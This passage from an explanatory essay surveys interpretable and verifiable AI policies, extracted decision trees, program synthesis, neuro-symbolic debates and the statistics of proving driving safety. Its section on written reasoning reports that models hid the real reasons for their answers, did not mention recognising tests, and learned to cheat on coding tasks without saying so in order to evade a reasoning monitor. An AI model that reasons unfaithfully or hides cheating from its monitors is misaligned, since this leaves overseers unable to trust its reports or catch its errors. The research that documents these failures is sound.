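2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
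4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree makes mistakes that the network does not, and so reaches situations the network never reached. An older method, DAgger, already did this. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly:

weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

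The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Suppose that 200 m from an obstacle, holding the speed has a value of 100 and braking has a value of 98, so the weight is the difference, 2. At 35 m, braking might have a value of 100 and accelerating a value of 0, so the weight is 100. VIPER then draws the second situation 50 times as often when it trains the tree, so more of the tree's branches are used to get such situations right.

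Counting how often a policy disagrees with the best policy can be a very misleading way to judge its performance. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which a policy that differs from the best policy in a single situation receives no reward, while another that agrees with the best policy in only one situation receives almost the maximum.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The team then proved several properties of extracted trees:

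| Task | Nodes | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the inputs do not alter the action, at five chosen game states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | The pole stays nearly upright for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | The system settles at its target from any nearby state | 3.9 seconds |

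For comparison, the team used Reluplex, a verifier by Katz and colleagues, to check the first property on a Pong network. The checks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states, and the check for a fifth had not finished after an hour. Newer verifiers are much faster, so the speed gap is probably smaller now.

These trees earned as much reward as the networks. On a harder task, controlling a simulated two-legged runner, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

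The proofs also have limits. The ten-step proof for the pole used a linear approximation of the equations of motion. For the settling property, imitating the network did not work, because the network had learned only to keep the pole from falling. The team had to extract the tree from a classical controller instead.

### A mistake that testing missed

The tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in tests, averaging the full 250 steps over 50 games, but the verifier found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

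Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to make it choose a safer action in that region. The verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is good evidence for the first three claimed gains, since they proved a property for all starting states, found a wrong rule and fixed it with a small edit. Retraining a network to fix one mistake could have introduced others.

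The original network did not make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other counterexamples. A proof about an extracted tree therefore does not cover the network, and engineers benefit from it only if they deploy the tree. If they keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, the two may differ in a situation that causes an accident.

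### Searching for a short program

A program can be shorter than a tree because it can do arithmetic. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs to drive a simulated racing car. One of the programs they found sets the accelerator roughly like this:

if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
otherwise: target = 0.40
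error = target − engine speed
acceleration = 3.97 × error + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (latest fall in engine speed)

The last line is a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that combines the present error, recent errors and the latest change. If the target engine speed is 0.40, the speed has just fallen from 0.381 to 0.380, and the last five errors add up to 0.1, then the acceleration is 0.079 + 0.001 + 0.049, or about 0.13. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

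Reading the program also shows that its first line, oddly, should rarely apply, because the car must be within 0.001 of the centre of the track. The car's position runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so on a road 10 m wide, 0.001 is 5 mm. Consistent with this, when the team allowed no "if" statements, the resulting program was only 0.04 seconds a lap slower on one track, although it was about 6 seconds slower on another.

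To find such programs, the researchers first train a network and write a sketch, which specifies the form a program may take, such as PID controllers joined by "if" statements. A search program lists short candidates that fit the sketch and tunes their numbers to match the network's actions. It then drives the car with the best candidate, computes what the network would do in the new situations, and searches again among similar programs. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

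Without a sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. The method therefore depends on someone who already knows roughly what a good policy looks like.

Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the acceleration always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this bound doesn't matter in practice because the simulator cuts off such extreme values anyway.

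The programs were slower than the networks. On the easier track, a lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3, and on the harder one it took 158.9 seconds instead of 109.7, which is 45% longer.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this loss with a method called PROPEL. It starts from a simple hand-written controller and trains a network to add small corrections to the controller's actions. It then searches for a program that imitates the corrected controller, trains new corrections for that program, and repeats. Because the network only makes corrections to a program, it stays close to what a program can express.

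The table gives the median lap time over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that ended in a crash in brackets.

| Track | Network | Program that imitates the network | Program from PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 s (24%) | 108.3 s (24%) | 93.7 s (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 s (28%) | 126.8 s (28%) | 119.2 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 s (40%) | 163.3 s (40%) | 147.3 s (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (68%) | 124.6 s (16%) |
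| Alpine-2 | Crashed (92%) | Crashed (92%) | 256.6 s (16%) |

The imitating programs crashed exactly as often as the networks, presumably because a program cannot learn to finish a lap from a network that never does. Imitation can also fail when the network is good. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly if no tree of that kind can approximate the network well.

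Some small networks can be translated directly into programs instead of being imitated by them. The distance network, for example, is equivalent to the hand-written "distance" function, which is a tree with one question and two leaves. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) used this connection between ReLU networks and trees to obtain short programs for several control problems. These programs did at least as well as those from specialised search methods, and often much better. If the translation is exact, a proof about the program also applies to the network. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so this works only for very small networks.

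### When a tree becomes too large to read

A person can follow a single decision even in a huge tree by answering one question after another until reaching a leaf, but understanding the whole policy is much harder. The tree for the two-legged runner has 4,879 leaves, and reading each for ten seconds would take more than 13 hours. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER's trees, which are explainable because someone can always list the conditions that led to an action, but not interpretable when they are deep, because people cannot do the computation themselves.

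No experiment has established a size at which trees become unreadable, and the limit surely depends on the questions in them. Size affects the five claimed gains differently, because a verifier can still check trees much larger than a person can understand.

Some extracted trees are larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink trees after extraction. Their algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the smaller tree. If the reward falls too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately.

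The algorithm accepts an edit only if the new tree passes what Ringer and Tokic call a non-inferiority test. Suppose the original tree scores 200 points, each edit may lower the score by up to 10, and the total loss may not exceed 40. If the current tree scores 185, the next must score at least 175. If the current tree scores 165, the next must score at least 160, because a lower score would exceed the limit on total loss.

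In drug trials, a non-inferiority test allows for chance differences between patients. This one only compares an average reward with a minimum, and the rewards can vary a lot. These are some of the steps when the algorithm pruned a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 90% |
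| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 64% |

Much of the original tree was unnecessary, since the tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. But removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points, which may have been a real loss or bad luck.

On the harder tasks, even unpruned trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned only 56% of the network's reward for running and 46% for walking. On the easier task of balancing a pole, pruning a tree from eight leaves to six did not reduce its reward.

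Pruning by visits also carries a safety risk. If obstacles are rare in the test drives, the "brake" leaf in the car example will be one of the least visited. Removing that leaf lowers the reward only if an obstacle appears during the tests. Engineers should therefore prove safety properties again after pruning.

### Readable scheduling policies

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, applied program search to factories. In job shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules, such as always starting the shortest available operation. The researchers' method, ProRL, finds a program that switches between five such rules, without imitating a network. One program has three leaves:

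if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0: choose the job with the most work remaining
otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0: choose the job with the fewest operations left
otherwise: choose the job with the shortest next operation

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. LD, JD and ST measure how unevenly work is spread over machines, jobs and operations. A manager can see that more free machines count against the first rule and in favour of the second. But predicting a decision takes up to ten multiplications, so a policy with few leaves can still be hard to follow.

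The results below show how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on a standard set of test problems:

| Jobs and machines | ProRL program | Network choosing among the same rules | Best single rule | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 9.1% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 0.02% |
| 50 and 15 | 5.8% | 14.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 and 20 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

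Here the readable policy beat the network and took about a third as long to train. However, the network was small, and some larger networks that build schedules directly did better than ProRL on many of the problems. Hu and colleagues also trained a new program for each scheduling problem, so the table does not show how well a program would do on a problem it was not trained on.

They limited programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, but did not test whether people understood the small ones. Their example of "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions. It shows that similar situations tend to lead to the same rule, but proves nothing about situations they did not sample.

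### Transformer programs that a tool can verify

The policies so far have a fixed number of inputs, while a language model must handle text of any length. C-RASP is a small programming language based on counting, which researchers designed to express what transformers can compute. This C-RASP program, written in words, checks whether square brackets match:

opened = number of "[" so far
closed = number of "]" so far
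violation = closed is greater than opened
accept if there has never been a violation and opened = closed

The program rejects the text "[]][" because it finds a violation at the third symbol, even though the final counts are equal.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for transformer programs. The verifier translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that already has good verification tools. The paper also presents a search method that learns programs from examples by making small random changes and mostly keeping those that help.

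When the search learned bracket matching from examples alone, its program was right on 99.5% of held-out texts, so a tester might have approved an incorrect program. In another experiment, the researchers already had a correct program and wanted a smaller equivalent. Whenever the verifier found a text on which the new program differed from the correct one, they added that text to the examples and searched again. For the bracket task, the verifier proved after 21 rounds that the two programs agreed on texts of every length.

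This succeeded for 15 of 18 tasks within the 300-second limit. A harder version, in which the program had to both fit the examples and obey a partial specification, succeeded for 11. No algorithm can verify every C-RASP program, so some failures are unavoidable however readable the programs are.

The team learned these programs directly rather than extracting them from trained transformers. The proofs therefore show that a program in a transformer-like language can be verified, but they do not apply to any existing language model.

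### Behaviour in new situations

The three-leaf tree lets anyone work out what the car will do at 73 m and 11 m/s, even if nobody has tested that case. But being able to predict a policy's action in a new situation doesn't mean the action is good.

Early studies suggested that readable policies also perform better in new situations. The 2018 racing programs completed all four unfamiliar tracks they were tested on, while the networks crashed on every one. It seemed plausible that the short programs had learned general driving rules and the networks had memorised the tracks they were trained on.

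Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, found a simpler explanation. The programs drove more slowly, which makes sharp turns easier. The researchers retrained the networks with half the reward for forward speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the first training track, and most of these also completed the two new tracks (76% and 69%). Only 4 of 15 networks learned the harder training track, but all four completed both of its new tracks. They averaged 3 seconds a lap faster than the program on one track and 33 seconds faster on the other.

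They found something similar in a grid world where an agent moves around and picks up markers. Earlier networks had received the whole grid as input, while the programs received only a few facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear. A simple network that received the same facts and its own previous action learned four of five tasks on small grids and then solved them perfectly on 100-by-100 grids. On the fifth task, both kinds of policy failed on the large grid.

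Performance in new situations is therefore a weak reason to prefer a readable policy. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on problems that need structures such as a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed), because networks have trouble learning such structures.

### Reading a network's plans and goals

Researchers can try to read a network's policy from its internal activity instead of replacing the network. Sokoban is a good test because it requires planning. The player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game without being programmed to plan.

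The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The predictions showed whole routes before the agent moved. When the researchers changed this activity to represent another route, the agent often followed the new one. An observer could therefore see a bad plan before the agent carried it out. But unlike a decision tree, the classifiers might miss something that affected the agent's choice.

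A network may also learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

"Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in training, so scores could not show which one the network had learned. An engineer reading a readable policy could notice that no rule referred to the coin. The researchers discovered the problem in the network by moving the coin, which requires someone to suspect that its position matters.

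Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the internals of a similar agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The agent was trained in mazes where the cheese it had to find was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese. Changing these channels could steer the agent towards other squares, though not reliably. The researchers had located part of the agent's goal but could not state its full policy as a rule.

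### Written reasoning as a partial view

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. People can read this text without extra work, but it describes one decision at a time rather than the whole policy, and it may leave out factors that influenced the decision.

To test whether a model's written reasoning gives the real reason for its answer, researchers can add a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a person who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

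More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not always write down that it had recognised a test. Lindsey's account of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that the unwritten part of the reasoning is growing.

Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour, because an incriminating sentence is good evidence that something is wrong. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore only weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

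### Whether people benefit from readable models

Most studies of readable policies count leaves or lines, on the assumption that smaller policies are clearer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues instead ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions.

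People who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's output. This supports the fourth claimed gain, at least for very small models. But they did not follow the model's advice more closely than the others did.

The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. In a later experiment that drew attention to the unusual features, people who saw the formula no longer seemed to do worse.

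The participants were members of the public judging one apartment after another, so the result may not apply to an engineer who studies a policy for weeks before deployment. It does agree with the capture-the-flag experiments, where people usually failed to notice that a short specification allowed the robot to lose. When people successfully repaired the Pong tree, a verifier had already found the counterexample, and they used the tree to understand and fix the problem. Readability may therefore be more useful for correcting a known mistake than for finding one.

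### Responsibility

People can trace a readable policy's decision to a particular rule. If the car with the 30 m threshold crashed, investigators could identify the wrong number, see who had approved it and calculate whether 35 m would have prevented the accident. Ringer and Tokic's algorithm also records every edit it accepts and the reward before and after each one, so investigators could tell whether pruning had removed an important branch.

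Investigators can often establish what a neural network did and who deployed it, but not which part of its training was at fault. It seems plausible that a readable policy would make the fault easier to find, but none of these studies tested whether investigators who have one reach better or faster conclusions. A readable rule also does not show who is to blame. If a search program chose a number in the rule, responsibility could lie with the people who wrote the program, those who set the reward or those who approved the result.

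### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well, and that one usually does when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. Her main example is a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

if the person is 18 to 20 and male: predict arrest
otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences: predict arrest
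otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences: predict arrest
otherwise: predict no arrest

On data from Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Anyone can check whether a court applied the list correctly, and a defendant can object to the use of sex in its first line. COMPAS can take more than 130 answers about a person. If each answer had a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one. A defendant who cannot see the formula has little chance of showing that an error mattered.

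Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well, and a large enough set of them is likely to include a simple one. On this view, people often choose a black box because they have not looked hard enough for a readable model.

One reply is that performance can matter more than understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If careful trials show that a network saves more patients than a readable model, more patients will die if doctors refuse to use it. Rudin's rule allows the network in that case, because the readable model performs worse. The disagreement is mainly about how often such cases occur, and the racing and walking experiments suggest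 they are common in control tasks.

A more basic difficulty is that many inputs, such as the pixels in an image, mean little individually. Rudin's rule list starts from a person's age and number of offences, while a self-driving car starts from a camera image. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as one bird's head with another's. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can see which parts the classifier matched, but a neural network still calculates how similar they are.

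Most of the readable policies described here avoid this difficulty by assuming that something else supplies the facts. The VIPER tree for Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image. On a real machine, a network would probably have to estimate these numbers, and a proof about the tree would hold only for the estimates. The robustness check partly remedies this by giving the largest error that would leave the tree's action unchanged. Bastani and colleagues checked five game states and found limits from 0.5 to 2.8 in the game's units. An engineer could compare these limits with the measured errors of the network that locates the ball, although five states are far too few to cover a whole game.

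## Surveys of researchers on combining methods

Neuro-symbolic systems combine learned networks with explicit rules, logic or programs, the tools of an older tradition called symbolic AI. Examples include a network with a shield and a language model that writes proofs for Lean. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) says that most members of a leading AI society think networks will need "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI to match human intelligence, but the survey behind that statement supports a weaker claim.

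### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning.

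| Topic | Answer | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Integrating learning and reasoning is very important (6 or 7 out of 7) | 76.9% |
| Reasoning | Explainability and verifiability are very important | 71.7% |
| Reasoning | Human-level reasoning needs at least 50% symbolic techniques | 61.8% |
| Reasoning | Human-level reasoning needs 25% symbolic techniques or less | 38.2% |
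| Reasoning | A process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning | 37.4% |
| Trustworthiness | New neural network architectures are important or very important | 77% |
| Trustworthiness | Enabling models to describe their reasoning is important or very important | 70% |
| Trustworthiness | Using understandable models instead of networks is important or very important | 61% |

Of the respondents who chose reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research, so they were not a random sample. About 200 people rated integration very important, or 42% of all 475 respondents. The share among all respondents could be between 42% and 87%, depending on the views of those who did not choose reasoning. Respondents also tended to endorse the topics they picked. For example, 31% answered questions about robots and other AI with a physical body, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment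 is important for the future of AI research. AAAI warns that this group was self-selected.

The question about symbolic techniques concerned capability, not safety. A respondent could believe that networks will reach human-level reasoning unaided and still want a proof checker to examine every output. The percentages are also ambiguous. When a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, the symbolic share is tiny if measured by program size, but 100% if measured by the steps that Lean checks. The two answers in the table add up to 100%, so respondents apparently chose from steps of 25 points, and anyone who favoured 40% would have had to round.

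Only 37.4% of respondents counted guaranteed correctness as a requirement for reasoning, and only 23.7% required a formal system and solver. Far more required the ability to incorporate knowledge (77.5%) or provide explanations (72.5%). So most of those who want to integrate "reasoning" with learning may not have proofs in mind. The panel members who wrote this chapter concluded that the success of formal methods should be communicated better. However, the question was about what "reasoning" means, and people often reason without guarantees, so respondents may still want guarantees from an aircraft controller.

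Respondents supported several different approaches to trustworthiness. The most popular option was better networks, while another was using understandable models *instead of* networks, which means replacing networks rather than combining them with other methods. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% rated both options important. These answers are consistent, because nobody had to choose between the options or divide a budget.

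### Belle and Marcus's argument

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for combining neural networks with symbolic systems because networks have six weaknesses. Networks are poor at structured reasoning, need a lot of data, do not easily incorporate expert knowledge, cannot explain their outputs, may break constraints, and do worse when conditions differ from those in training. Symbolic systems are strong on several of these points, but they cannot handle raw images and sound. Belle and Marcus therefore want networks to recognise patterns and symbolic systems to reason about them.

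One of their examples is the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. A language model that answers from memory may get it wrong. If an extension connects the model to Wolfram Alpha, a program that looks up and calculates facts, the model only has to translate the question into a query.

Combining methods can also reduce the training data needed. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, built a system in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

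Belle and Marcus think neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but "not sufficient on its own". They acknowledge that a network may violate a rule that its developers included in training. Developers often add such a rule as a penalty, and training may leave some violations in place if they improve performance elsewhere. For instance, penalties did not stop the unshielded agent near the gravity well from crashing. Belle and Marcus also accept that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

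Their definition of neuro-symbolic AI is very broad. They leave open whether connecting a model to a Python interpreter counts as much as connecting it to a logic solver, and they see a similar approach in AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures and has geometric constraints built into its design. A broader definition makes it more likely that future AI will be neuro-symbolic, but it also makes that prediction less useful to an engineer deciding what to build.

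### The scaling objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is the best-known critic of hand-built components. In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", he argued that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods with more computing power had then overtaken those systems. In chess, for example, programs based on human strategies lost to programs that used more general methods. If this pattern continues, a hand-built component may help for a few years and then hold a system back, because it contains only what its designers knew. In 2025, Sutton told the journal Nature that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

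Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One possible reason is that training follows the slope of the error, while a logical rule is either true or false and has no slope. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the symbolic part does not need a slope of its own. Suppose a network gives two independent events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and a rule requires both. The rule then holds with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Raising the first probability by 0.01 raises the result by 0.002, so the result has a slope that training can follow, even though the rule itself has none.

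The strength of Sutton's argument depends on what the symbolic component contains. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, has collected more than 25 million statements of common sense, some of which have exceptions, such as "people love their children". Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who is willing to use any method that works, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". A proof checker, by contrast, contains rules of inference instead of opinions about the world. It does not limit which proofs a network can discover, and it becomes more useful as networks get better at writing them. Search is also one of the general methods Sutton favours, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, combines a network with a tree of legal moves.

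### AI results since the survey

Belle and Marcus support their case with tests from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at carrying out exact procedures. These tests are out of date, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which identified Breakout from a network's raw weights, have overcome some of these weaknesses without a symbolic component, as Sutton would have expected.

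But some of the most impressive results have come from combining neural and symbolic methods. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, uses a language model to guide a search for Lean proofs. Lean also checked the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marra and colleagues describe symbolic methods as "already central" to the development of leading models, because developers use solvers and proof checkers both to train the models and to assist them afterwards. In training, a model can attempt millions of proofs, and the checker can mark each one without human help. Supporters of scaling and supporters of symbolic methods can both reasonably cite this as evidence, since it scales up training but uses a symbolic program as the grader.

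The scaling objection is much weaker when the aim is a guarantee, because Sutton's examples concern which systems perform best. A larger network may make fewer mistakes, but good performance doesn't prove that it will handle untested inputs correctly, as KataGo's defeats showed. An engineer who needs a proof may accept a component that makes the system slightly less capable.

### Disagreement about what to add

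According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey also thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. This is fairly strong evidence that researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling alone would be enough. It doesn't show that they favored adding logic, since a respondent might have thought that AI needed a new network architecture or a robot body instead.

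Even researchers who favour neuro-symbolic AI disagree about what it is. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025), De Smet and De Raedt describe an "alphabet soup" of systems with no generally accepted formal definition. They prefer a strict definition that requires learning and logical reasoning to be integrated in a principled way. A chatbot that occasionally calls a calculator might not qualify, although Belle and Marcus would probably include it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the literature, adds that the methods have no common basis for comparison because benchmarks are inconsistent.

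In February 2025, the US National Science Foundation brought together specialists in verification, control and machine learning for a workshop on safe AI. They included Osbert Bastani and Armando Solar-Lezama, who helped develop VIPER. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists neuro-symbolic programming as a promising area, along with monitoring during use, statistical guarantees, better benchmarks and interpretability. The participants considered formal verification hard to scale and often unable to handle properties that depend on meaning. They also worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe.

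For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety research, and 53 did so. A high rating for importance meant that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. A high rating for tractability meant that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Monitoring language-model agents scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. The researchers rated work on understanding models' internal mechanisms as highly important but not tractable on that budget.

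These scores are rough because each expert rated only a few of the 105 areas. Nine people rated agent monitoring, but some other leading areas had only three or four ratings. Still, the priorities differ from those in the AAAI reasoning answers, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the question and the respondents. Interpretability researchers also do not agree on a single addition, and Barez and colleagues present their field as one safeguard among several.

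*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining learning with formal reasoning is not a niche approach. But people who write position papers about a method usually work on it, so their support is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. The same caution applies to the AAAI panel, whose chair, Francesca Rossi, works at IBM. IBM promotes neuro-symbolic AI, and its *Beyond big models* quotes her in favour of "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger".

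Supporters can be candid about the problems, however. Marra and colleagues discuss a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians:

if there is a red light or a pedestrian: stop

A network supplies the two facts. If it learns to label every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so neither the rule nor the training data reveals the mistake. But if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will not stop for a pedestrian. A proof about the rule would not prevent this, because it assumes that the network labels pedestrians correctly.

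Labelling pedestrians in the training images would fix this case, but people would have to decide in advance which concepts the network should learn. Another obstacle is that calculating the exact probability that a logical formula is true is #P-hard and can require counting an enormous number of combinations. Approximations are faster but may weaken the guarantee.

Researchers therefore seem to agree broadly that networks alone are not enough, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Many also support combining learning with some kind of reasoning. They agree less on whether to add a logic solver, a monitor, better tests or a different network, and on how much of a system should be symbolic.

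### The record of earlier surveys

Even a clear consensus among researchers would be weak evidence about which method will succeed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked AI researchers and theorists which approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several answers. Of the 170 who responded, 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware, 35.5% large datasets and 21.3% logic-based systems. Networks, hardware and data became the main ingredients of today's language models, yet each was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents.

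Experts have also disagreed widely about the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis the year after the survey.

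## Evidence from deployed systems and certification

Engineers who cannot prove a network is safe can still run it many times and count its failures, and regulators can examine how a company built and tested it.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). If pn is 3, that chance is about 5%. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

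p ≤ 3/n

because a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance if the failure rate were any higher. A thousand clean trials rule out rates above 0.3% in this sense, but a rate of 0.2% is still quite possible.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need about

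3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a fatal crash. By the same formula, their record was compatible with up to 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for a similar claim about injuries.

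The 275 million miles is a minimum, because the company needs more miles if any deaths occur. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would still have at least one about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the fleet's fatality rate were close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars.

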